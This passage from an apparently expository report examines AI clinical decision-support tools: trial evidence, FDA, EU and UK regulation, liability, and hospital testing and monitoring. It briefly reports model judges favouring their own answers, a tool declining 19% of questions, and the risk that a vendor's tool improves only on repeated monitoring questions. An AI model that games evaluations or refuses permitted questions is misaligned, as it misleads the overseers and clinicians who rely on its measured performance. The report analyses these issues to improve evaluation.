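| Sivaraman and colleagues, single recommendation | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

The model alone did best in each of the first four rows, which supports Emanuel and colleagues. But Everett and colleagues used the same cases as Goh and colleagues, and the collaborative design in the Everett trial closed most of the gap that ordinary chat had left. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

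In the sepsis trial, researchers used the records of 6,928 patients to estimate that following the AI system would have led to better outcomes overall than the original clinicians' decisions did. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, and those were the cases the physicians in the trial received. A hospital that removed human review because the system was better on average would have lost the people who could improve the system's worst recommendations.

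Epocrates points out that nearly all the evidence in the *JAMA* article comes from written cases and simulations. Two of the four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care. One is chief executive of an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. Those interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

The profession's reply has been weaker than it could be. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he calls "an art". His argument doesn't address the accuracy figures. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji makes the better point that doing well on measurable tasks does not always improve patients' health. He cites the Kenyan trial, but that trial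 tested clinicians working with AI, so it is equally evidence against the claim that the combination improves outcomes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the available studies and found that clinicians working with a model did not always outperform the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving.

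For an evidence-synthesis tool, the objection is strongest when a question has one right answer and includes every fact needed to find it, such as the maximum dose of a drug for a given level of kidney function. If the tool has proved accurate on such questions and the cited guideline is current, doctors should have a specific reason to depart from its answer. A design that encouraged them to trust their instincts instead would probably harm patients.

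The objection is much weaker when the answer depends on information the tool doesn't have. In most of these experiments, the model received the same written case as the physicians, so the physicians had little to add. In a clinic, the doctor can learn that the patient has been vomiting for three days, and can ask the 68-year-old which they would consider worse, a heart attack or a bleed. A more accurate model would still need someone to gather this information, and the doctor usually carries legal responsibility for the choice.

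## Meeting the legal tests for independent review

In the US, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for clinicians depends partly on whether they can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, so vendors can sell it without FDA clearance. The EU has no such exemption.

### The four criteria in US law

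The exemption is in section 360j of title 21 of the U.S. Code. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance of 29 January, explains how the agency interprets it. To qualify, a vendor must intend its software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records, peer-reviewed studies or guidelines;
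3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to enable that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device. The guidance is not binding, and vendors can satisfy the law in other ways.

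The potassium example shows the difference between the first two criteria. A result of 2.4 in the patient's record is medical information, so a tool may use it. Software that converts a laboratory instrument's electrical response into that result is a device because it processes a signal. If the doctor uploaded the patient's ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and asked the tool to interpret the trace, that function would also be a device. FDA judges each function separately, so one product, such as a general-purpose chatbot that accepts images, can contain both device and non-device functions.

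The second criterion also limits which sources a tool can use. FDA expects information other than studies and guidelines to be similarly verified, reliable and complete. A tool that searches the open web is therefore less likely to meet the criterion than one restricted to journals and guidelines.

Under the third criterion, software can offer a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a specific instruction. Its recommendations must also be for professionals, because FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. Vendors therefore have a legal reason to verify that their users are clinicians.

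### What FDA recommends for the fourth criterion

The table applies FDA's main recommendations to the potassium question.

| FDA's recommendation | What the tool could show |
|---|---|
| State the purpose, the intended users and the patients | "For clinicians treating adults. Not for emergencies." |
| Identify the inputs and how to obtain them | Age 71, thiazide, potassium 2.4, with the date of the test |
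| Describe the method, data and validation in plain language | How the tool searches and summarises, how often test answers were right, and which patient groups the tests left out |
| Identify the sources, for example with a date or version | "Randomised trial, March 2019" |
| Show missing inputs and other unknowns | "No magnesium result in the record" |
| Avoid information overload | The missing magnesium first, the validation results one click away |

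Validation may be the hardest of these for a vendor. FDA recommends describing the results of clinical studies that tested the software's recommendations, so that clinicians can judge the software's limits for their own patients. Even a good description of the thiazide trial does not meet this recommendation, because the trial tested a drug and not the software.

FDA's guidance mentions AI techniques only as one example of a method that vendors should describe. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) complains that the guidance is silent on AI. At a March town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official said that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review.

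Citations that a model adds after writing from memory remain a difficulty. The law refers to the *basis* for the recommendation, and a passage the model never used was not the basis, even if it supports the statement. FDA does not address this problem.

The criterion also depends on what the vendor intends, so a vendor may be able to meet it without showing that clinicians review anything. FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests, and it may request the results if it doubts that a tool qualifies. But the officials had no specific tests to recommend. This is a weakness, because physicians in the CORA study read the cited passages and still followed wrong answers.

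FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Until January, FDA applied this rule under the third criterion. It has now moved the rule to the fourth, though the version of 6 January left a stray reference under the third. The National Law Review noticed the reference, and FDA deleted it on 29 January. Because software for urgent decisions now fails the fourth criterion, it doesn't benefit from FDA's new leniency towards single recommendations, described below, which covers only software that meets the other three criteria.

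Nobody outside FDA can say exactly what "time-critical" means. The National Law Review warns that the term could cover many health care settings. At the town hall, officials said that software predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails the test, but that not all software predicting harm within 24 hours does. They also said that use in acute care does not determine whether software is time-critical.

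A potassium of 2.4 usually needs urgent treatment, so a function that recommended a treatment for that patient could be a device, even if one that summarised studies of thiazides was not. A function that gave a doctor a direct answer for treating anaphylaxis could be a device for the same reason. Showing the dose from the official label or a guideline is probably safer for the vendor than generating a dose for the patient, because FDA does not count software as decision support if it only displays medical information.

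### A single recommendation

Software that gives one specific recommendation still fails the third criterion. In January, however, FDA said it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Another is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Such software is still legally a device, and FDA could change its policy without a vote in Congress.

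The best argument for the change is that the old rule could make answers worse. If a 68-year-old had a bleeding ulcer last year, a tool should not have to list aspirin as an option so that its vendor can avoid regulation. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* also raised a legal objection, that FDA's 2022 version added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the law. Congress wrote "recommendations", and it is hard to see why a single recommendation should not count.

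On the other side, DocNotes' blog post *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) accepts the principle but warns that the guidance as a whole lets more sophisticated software operate without FDA oversight. The quality of explanations will vary, and automation bias is real. In practice, the vendor's software first determines whether only one option is appropriate, and the doctor may never see the option it dismissed. If a tool gave a single recommendation in 300 of 1,000 answers and was wrong to do so in 5% of those 300 (invented figures), 15 patients would have lost a reasonable alternative without their doctor knowing. FDA's antibiotic example suggests a loose standard, because several antibiotics are often reasonable for the same infection.

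The evidence on formats doesn't show that the old rule protected patients. In the sepsis trial, physicians who saw a list of options did no better than those who saw one recommendation. The change seems reasonable as long as the tool also shows which alternatives it ruled out and why. A single line such as "Aspirin is not listed because of the bleeding ulcer in 2025" lets a doctor object if the record is wrong.

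### Applying the criteria to a literature tool

FDA's list of examples includes software that matches a patient's medical information to peer-reviewed publications. This software meets the first three criteria, so its status depends on the fourth. Two other examples show how FDA applies that criterion to tools that rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies.

The qualifying tool ranks chemotherapy drugs. It explains how it selected the studies, identifies their full reports and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether it was randomised. It also shows the warnings on each drug's label and which studies most closely match the patient.

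The tool that fails the test for independent review ranks treatments for depression. It states its purpose, is not for urgent use and shows which patient details it used. But it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies most relevant to the patient or show the warnings. The FDA therefore concludes that a clinician could not independently review its recommendations.

In the first example, the software "identifies" the full reports, while in the second it fails because it does not make them available. A tool that links to a paper behind a paywall identifies the report but may not make it available, so the examples do not settle whether it would pass. Vendors should take seriously the stricter reading, that the full report must be available, because even an exact quotation is not the full report. They could negotiate the right to show clinicians any paper the tool cites.

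In the case of the 68-year-old with a coronary calcium score of 400, a tool that takes the score from the radiologist's report is using medical information, but one that calculates it from the CT scan is analysing an image and is a device. The one-word answer "No" would fail the third criterion. It would probably not qualify for the leniency either, because the US Preventive Services Task Force and the ACC give different advice, which suggests that more than one option is appropriate.

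The longer sample answer does much better because it gives options, dates and the limits of the evidence. To follow FDA's recommendations, the vendor would still need to add the full reports, an explanation of how the tool chose the studies, and the tool's validation results. If the tool also used the patient's chart, it should report whether it found any history of bleeding, because a blank field does not mean the patient has never had a bleed.

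Vendors make this assessment themselves, though they can ask FDA for a formal determination (a 513(g) request). A hospital should ask to see the vendor's written analysis and check that it covers the version on offer. An analysis written for a tool that answered general questions may no longer hold once the vendor connects the tool to patient records.

### Disclosure rules for health records software

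Separate US rules apply to software that comes with electronic health records. The *HTI-1 Final Rule* from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme for these records, took effect in March 2024. Developers had to comply with its decision-support requirements from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 "source attributes" that developers must disclose about how they built, validated and maintain each tool.

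ONC now proposes to abolish these "model cards". Its fact sheet on the proposed rule, HTI-5, titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. Comments closed on 27 February 2026. ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal in late August, so the existing duties remained in force.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports two reasons for the cut: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Related risk-management requirements would also be removed, it says. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. A hospital committee that reads a card once, before buying a tool, can protect every doctor who later uses it, so the cards can be valuable even if ONC is right that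 doctors rarely read them between patients.

The effect on literature tools would be limited. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty covers predictive tools, including AI, that developers supply as part of certified health records software. A doctor who opens a separate website on her phone already gets no model card. If ONC abolishes the cards, hospitals will have to ask for the same information in their contracts. FDA's recommendations will still give vendors a reason to produce much of it, but only if they want to stay outside device regulation.

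### The EU

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating patients, even if the doctor can check its sources. A tool that only searches a library of papers is normally not a device, but one that applies the literature to a particular patient probably is. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the earlier directive that software which uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device.

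Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess any product in class IIa or higher before it is sold. A missed cause of severe potassium loss can be fatal, so a vendor could not safely assume that class IIa applies.

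The EU's AI Act adds further duties. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs that independent assessment. Two of its articles cover much of the same ground as FDA's fourth criterion:

- **Article 13** requires providers to give the organisations using a system enough information to interpret its output, including its accuracy, its limitations and the measures for human oversight.
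- **Article 14** requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

In the US, a vendor that enables independent review can avoid device regulation. In the EU, a vendor must enable human oversight and also meet the device rules, so good citations don't exempt it. The EU approach protects patients better from a tool that shows excellent sources but still misleads doctors, because someone other than the vendor must assess the tool. The EU approach also costs more and delays products.

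The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for other high-risk uses, which the Act lists separately, start on 2 December 2027. The medical device rules already apply, but they may change before the high-risk duties start. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission has called for evidence on proposed amendments.

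### The UK and OpenEvidence's withdrawal

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Whether software counts as a device under these regulations also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. The MHRA generally treats software that applies automated reasoning to a patient's data as a device, but usually not reference information that clinicians interpret for themselves. A tool that takes patient details is therefore likely to be a device. Craven (2026) reported in *Recon* on 10 September that the UK had unveiled recommendations for regulating AI in medicine, so the rules may change further.

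OpenEvidence left the UK and EU in spring 2026. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* dates the first report to 28 April. In a notice to visitors, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" in the EU and the UK, citing the EU AI Act "among other rules". It also invited users to "make their voice heard", so the notice was partly an appeal for political support.

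The AI Act cannot be the whole explanation, though it is the only one the company named. The Act does not apply in the UK, although Telehealth and Telecare Aware suggests that UK guidance had been following the EU's approach. In April, the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were still more than a year away, even under the original timetable. The existing device rules were a more immediate obstacle in both the UK and the EU, at least for answers about individual patients.

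The withdrawal protects European patients from mistakes by a tool that no European body had assessed as a device, but their doctors will still want quick answers, and some will turn to general chatbots. Because the device rules depend on intended purpose, a chatbot whose maker claims no medical use can fall outside them, while a specialised tool with better references may still be covered.

### Who is liable

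Neither the FDA exemption nor the AI Act determines who pays when a patient is harmed. In the US, that depends mainly on state malpractice law, under which courts judge whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given. Courts have decided few cases about advice from language models, so what follows applies general principles.

Suppose the tool attributes the potassium of 2.4 to the thiazide, the doctor sends the patient home, and the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm that night. Having relied on the tool would be a weak defence, because a competent doctor should know that a level this low needs urgent attention. The doctor's defence would be stronger if the error was one a careful colleague could not have caught, such as a wrong figure in a current guideline.

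Suppose the tool advises a doctor to check a patient's magnesium, she ignores the advice, and low magnesium turns out to be the cause of the patient's problem. Ignoring software is not negligent in itself. But if competent doctors would have ordered the test anyway, the patient's lawyer could use the tool's log to show that she had a reminder on her screen. As more doctors use such tools, courts might also come to expect her to consult one. In either situation, a short note explaining why she didn't follow the advice would help her, provided the reason concerns the patient.

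In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. A language model's summary is not such a body of opinion, but the guidelines it cites may be evidence of one.

Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence, and possibly for choosing a tool badly or failing to train staff. Claims against vendors are harder to predict. A US vendor would probably argue that its terms exclude medical advice and that the doctor was supposed to check the sources. Calling an answer reviewable therefore helps the vendor both avoid FDA oversight and shift blame to the doctor. Hospitals should check the contract for terms that shift blame this way, and negotiate who pays for errors that a reasonable check would not have revealed.

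The EU is making it easier to bring claims against vendors. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive does not remove a doctor's own liability for negligence under national law.

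### Reviewing the basis in a short visit

In its examples of qualifying software, FDA assumes that clinicians have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. This is doubtful in ordinary practice. If an answer rests on six papers and each takes five minutes to check, a full review takes half an hour, twice the length of a 15-minute visit. FDA excludes urgent decisions because clinicians lack time for review, but it makes no similar allowance for crowded schedules, which have the same effect.

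A narrower duty is realistic. If the supporting passages appear beside the six statements, checking them all at 30 seconds each would take three minutes. Often only one or two statements determine what happens to the patient, and checking those would take a minute or less.

Doctors need time to check a tool's answers, even if each check takes only a minute. A hospital that buys the tool to fit more patients into a clinic, but relies on its doctors to verify every answer, leaves them no time to do so. It should set aside time for checking answers about high-risk treatments and let doctors postpone decisions that can safely wait. The vendor should test whether clinicians can find errors in the time they will have in clinic, because a clinician who can find an error in half an hour may miss it in one minute.

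## Testing a tool before adoption and monitoring it afterwards

Two large comparisons of clinical AI tools published in the summer of 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, so a hospital could cite either one to justify its choice. The reasons they disagree are a good guide to what a hospital should test for itself.

### Two studies with opposite results

Vishwanath and Oermann (2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models. The study, from NYU Langone Health, first appeared in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 12 June 2026. The general models did better on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking rules. They also did better on 100 real questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's secure version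 of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers to these 100 questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each answer.

The journal's *Peer Review File* gives average marks of 3.52 to 3.62 for the general models, 3.27 for Google's AI Overview (the summary shown above search results), 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, although they often disagreed about individual answers. OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity. If its overall mark is a simple average of four scores, the other three averaged about 3.37, so part of the gap reflects how clearly the answers were written. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

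UpToDate Expert AI declined 19% of the questions, which makes its results hard to interpret. Suppose a tool declines 19 of 100 questions and averages 3.6 on the rest. If the raters give each refusal the lowest mark of 1, the tool's average falls to 3.1, below the average of a tool that answered every question fairly badly. Buyers should ask how any study counted refusals.

Feng and colleagues found the reverse with Real-POCQi, a set of 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Physicians saw answers from two systems side by side and chose the better one on five measures. OpenEvidence was ahead on every measure, and its win difference (the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost) ranged from 25 points for accuracy to 39 for source quality.

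| | NYU Langone study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | The hospital's own GPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | A mark for each answer | A choice between two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Typed into the website | Automated connection (API) |
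| Best rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

The win difference measures which answers physicians preferred, so a difference of 25 points doesn't mean that OpenEvidence was right 25% more often. On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. Counting only answers that physicians called "much better" reduces OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy to about 10 points.

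OpenEvidence also led on verifiability, by 26 points, but the physicians in this main analysis saw no citations, so they were guessing how easy an answer would be to check. A smaller group that saw citations put OpenEvidence 60 points ahead, though the citation style may have revealed which system they were reading. Agreement between raters on verifiability was only slightly better than chance. Neither study checked whether the cited passages supported the answers.

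### Why the results differ

Each kind of tool did best on questions from its own users. Clinicians may ask a chatbot for help with a complicated case and ask OpenEvidence for a drug's side effects, so each set of questions may have favoured the kind of tool it was collected from.

That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench questions. General models did better on these in the NYU study, while physicians in the other study preferred OpenEvidence, by 14 points on accuracy. Part of the disagreement must therefore come from the grading or from changes in the tools. Vishwanath and Oermann graded the HealthBench answers using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models they were testing. Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons and found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Its rankings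 correlated at −0.20 with the physicians', and combining the three models did little better (−0.07). *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) investigates the same problem with eight models and the same 620 questions.

Newer general models don't explain the difference between the two studies. The second study used later versions of GPT and Claude, which should have helped the general models' results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in both, came first on the NYU questions, but its win difference for accuracy on Real-POCQi was −2 points. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, but nobody outside the company can check because the company gave Feng and colleagues no version number.

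How the NYU researchers accessed OpenEvidence may also matter. In a third study, described below, clinical products scored lower when people typed questions by hand than when software sent them, wherever the researchers could compare the two. The test dates differed, so updates could explain some of the difference, but it suggests that the NYU study may have understated what OpenEvidence can do, although doctors do use the website.

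OpenEvidence helped design the data collection for the favourable study, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 149 (1.2%) completed the survey, and just over half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. However, none of the study's authors works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence also ranked first among physicians who didn't use it. The study's questions, answers and ratings are public, whereas the NYU team released only a sample of its 100 questions.

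The peer reviewers had already found several of the weaknesses in the NYU study. The first version used one OpenAI model to grade another on an OpenAI benchmark, which one reviewer called "epistemic circularity". The researchers responded by adding the 12 physicians and the panel of three models. The reviewer welcomed this but wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence, and noted that the paper still did not compare citation quality, cost or speed.

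Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence went further and demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and published the paper after it refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the authors disclosed their interests as the journal required. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes the company's other argument, that general models had already been trained on the benchmark questions. This is a fair objection to MedQA and HealthBench, which are public, but it doesn't apply to the 100 private questions.

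By September, OpenEvidence was promoting a perfect MedQA score for its new research model, Darwin (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives scores of 99.1% to 99.7% for three general models on the same 660 questions, so each missed two to six. A test on which every system scores above 99% can't help a hospital choose between them. Darwin is also not the model most clinicians use, and OpenEvidence cautions that benchmarks test a model without a doctor.

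In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded comparison at several hospitals, raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model, to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified in the EU as a class IIb medical device. Certification therefore doesn't guarantee the best answers, and a tool's rank can depend on the specialty.

### Harmful errors and omissions

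A doctor may prefer an answer that would harm the patient, so doctors' preferences don't fully measure a tool's safety. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much harm could result if doctors followed an AI system's advice exactly as written. A 2026 version of the study covers 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical tools that use retrieval.

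The researchers used 100 written requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered so that nobody could identify the patients. They listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take for each case, 4,249 in all. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending a bad action and leaving out a good one both counted as errors, and an error was severe only if all three physicians agreed.

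In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue taking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next infusion with precautions. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in that plan.

The systems made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences between them. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than no advice.

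*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six general models, which had higher harm scores for what they left out than for what they recommended. Claude Opus did the grading and was one of the models tested, so the exact scores should be treated with caution.

NOHARM's percentages are not rates of injury. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A tool that answers a narrow question about thiazides should not lose marks for failing to plan the whole visit. But if it recommends stopping the drug and leaves out the urgent treatment that a potassium of 2.4 usually needs, the omission could be fatal. A hospital should therefore decide before testing which omissions count as errors. NOHARM also did not evaluate citations.

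The 2026 version also includes a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, and would have scored higher than it did if they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans. Those who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and sending more messages did not predict a better plan.

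Evidence about OpenEvidence was limited before these studies. A systematic review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found only 11 peer-reviewed evaluations up to January 2026. In these evaluations, OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations and did best on questions that guidelines answer. Its accuracy varied on complex cases, and it sometimes misinterpreted sources that it had cited correctly. It also tended to reinforce doctors' decisions rather than change them, which is a concern if those decisions were wrong.

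### A hospital's own test

A hospital can avoid several of these problems by using its own questions and raters. It should collect real questions from its clinicians, remove identifying details and keep the set private. Including questions from clinicians who use different tools, and from those who use none, would avoid favouring one product. The set of 400 questions below is a reasonable size for a large hospital.

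| Type of question | Number | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local questions | 300 | "Is low potassium a normal side effect of thiazides?" | Summarises the evidence and mentions important harms |
| Unanswerable | 40 | "How many deaths over 20 years does aspirin prevent if doctors choose patients by calcium score?" | Reports that no trial has tested this |
| False premise | 30 | "How quickly do thiazides raise potassium?" | Explains that thiazides usually lower it |
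| Missing patient fact | 30 | "What dose of enoxaparin should this 80-year-old have?" | Asks for weight and kidney function |

Before the test, specialists should write down what each answer must contain, which omissions would be dangerous, and what counts as a serious error. One workable definition is an error that could cause death, lasting harm or an emergency admission if a doctor followed the answer. The hospital should also set its pass marks before the test, because people who already like a product will find reasons to excuse its failures.

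Staff should ask the questions through the same interface that clinicians will use, and record the date, settings and version. They should repeat some questions with irrelevant details changed. In NOHARM, adding details that did not affect the correct advice lowered every model's performance, though the drop was smaller for the clinical tools than for the general ones.

Two specialists in the relevant field should then mark each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They should also mark answers found with the hospital's existing reference works, so that the hospital can tell whether the new tool is an improvement. All answers should be shown in the same format, without product names.

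Marking 400 answers twice takes about 133 hours for each tool if each specialist spends ten minutes on an answer. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers, which is enough time to form a preference but not to open the sources.

A language model can do some of the grading if people have already decided what a correct answer contains. NOHARM's automated grader matched answers against the specialists' list and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models did badly in Feng and colleagues' study, where they simply had to choose the better answer. A hospital could let a model check answers against its specialists' list, then have people review a random sample and every suspected serious error.

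The results should stay separate:

| Score | What to report |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers with a serious error, and share with any error |
| Omissions | Share of the essential warnings and actions that the answers included |
| Support | Share of all statements that their cited passages fully support |
| Calibration | For each confidence label, the share of answers that were correct |
| Gaps | Share of the trick questions handled properly, and share of ordinary questions wrongly declined |

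A single overall mark would let clear writing compensate for a dangerous omission.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the specialists find no serious errors in the 300 ordinary answers. The true rate may still be above zero. If each answer has a probability *p* of a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

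(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/*n*

| Answers with no serious error | Serious error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

OpenEvidence users ask an average of 39.5 questions a month. If 500 clinicians in a hospital each asked that many, a 1% rate of seriously wrong answers would mean almost 200 such answers every month. A perfect score on 300 questions doesn't rule out a rate that high. If the specialists found one serious error instead of none, the upper limit on the error rate would rise to about 1.6%.

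The calculation also depends on the specialists noticing every serious error. If they notice only 80%, the true rate could be as high as about 1.25% even when they find none in 300 answers. The calculation applies only to a random sample of the questions that clinicians ask, so the hospital should leave out the 100 trick questions. It should calculate separate figures for those, which will be less precise. Even if the tool handles all 40 unanswerable questions properly, its true failure rate on such questions could be as high as about 7%.

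A test of this size can identify a bad tool but is too small to rank two good ones. A hospital would need roughly 770 questions per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between serious error rates of 1% and 3%. Even NOHARM, with 1,100 tasks, found no significant differences between its four clinical tools. Hospitals would do better to share the work, because ten hospitals that each marked 300 different questions on the same version of a tool could together rule out a serious error rate above 0.1%.

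### A user test with planted errors

The hospital also needs to know how its clinicians respond to wrong answers, since many clinicians followed the deliberately wrong advice they were given in the trials. Thirty clinicians could each work through 12 invented cases on the tool's real screen, in the time they would have in clinic. Four of the answers would contain a planted error, such as a dose ten times too high, an outdated threshold, a missing warning or a citation that does not support its sentence. The organisers should tell the clinicians beforehand that some answers contain errors, but not which ones, and explain every error afterwards.

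This gives 120 encounters with a wrong answer. If clinicians caught 60% of the errors, the margin of uncertainty would be about 9 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because each clinician contributes four results. The hospital should report the catch rate separately for each kind of error, since a missing warning will probably be the hardest to notice.

The organisers should also count how often clinicians rejected correct advice or left out a useful suggestion, as the physicians in NOHARM often did. Comparing these clinicians with a group that works through the same cases without the tool would show whether the tool improves decisions overall.

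### Monitoring after adoption

Vendors can change a tool after a hospital has tested it. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence announced in September that it would replace its default model with an upgraded one, Osler. Both comparisons from the summer therefore tested an older product. One company told the NOHARM researchers that it was in the middle of an update and asked them to repeat their test.

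A contract should require the vendor to show a version number with every answer, give notice of significant changes to the language model, document collection or search, and let the hospital test a new version before clinicians use it. Vendors of free websites may refuse, and the hospital then has to detect changes itself.

One way to monitor a tool after adoption is to ask it the same 50 questions every week. The wording of its answers will vary, so staff or software should compare the doses, effect sizes, warnings and sources instead of the text. If an update made 5% of answers seriously wrong, 50 questions would have a 92% chance of producing at least one seriously wrong answer. If it made 1% seriously wrong, the chance would be only 40%. Repeating the questions can therefore catch a large failure quickly, but it can miss a small decline.

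A vendor may also see the repeated questions in its logs and, deliberately or not, improve the tool only on those. NOHARM shows how to detect this. It trained a model on the 30% of its cases that it had published, and the model scored almost perfectly on those but not on the cases kept private. A hospital can similarly add ten new questions a week and check whether the tool does much better on the old ones.

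Clinicians need an error-reporting button that saves the question, the answer, the sources and the tool's version. A pharmacist or doctor should review possible serious errors the same day and warn anyone else who received similar advice. Clinicians can report only the mistakes they notice, so a low number of reports doesn't show that errors are rare.

Specialists should review a random sample of the tool's real answers, perhaps 50 a month. If they found no serious errors in the 300 answers reviewed over six months, they could rule out a serious error rate above 1%. But if the vendor replaced the model in the fourth month, only the answers given after the change would apply to the current tool.

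### Advertising and conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence sells advertising, including to drug companies. The revenue pays for free access that some clinicians could not otherwise afford, but it gives the company an interest in how its users prescribe. None of the studies above tested whether advertising affects the answers. Even when an answer is accurate, an advertisement beside it could influence a doctor, as one in a journal can.

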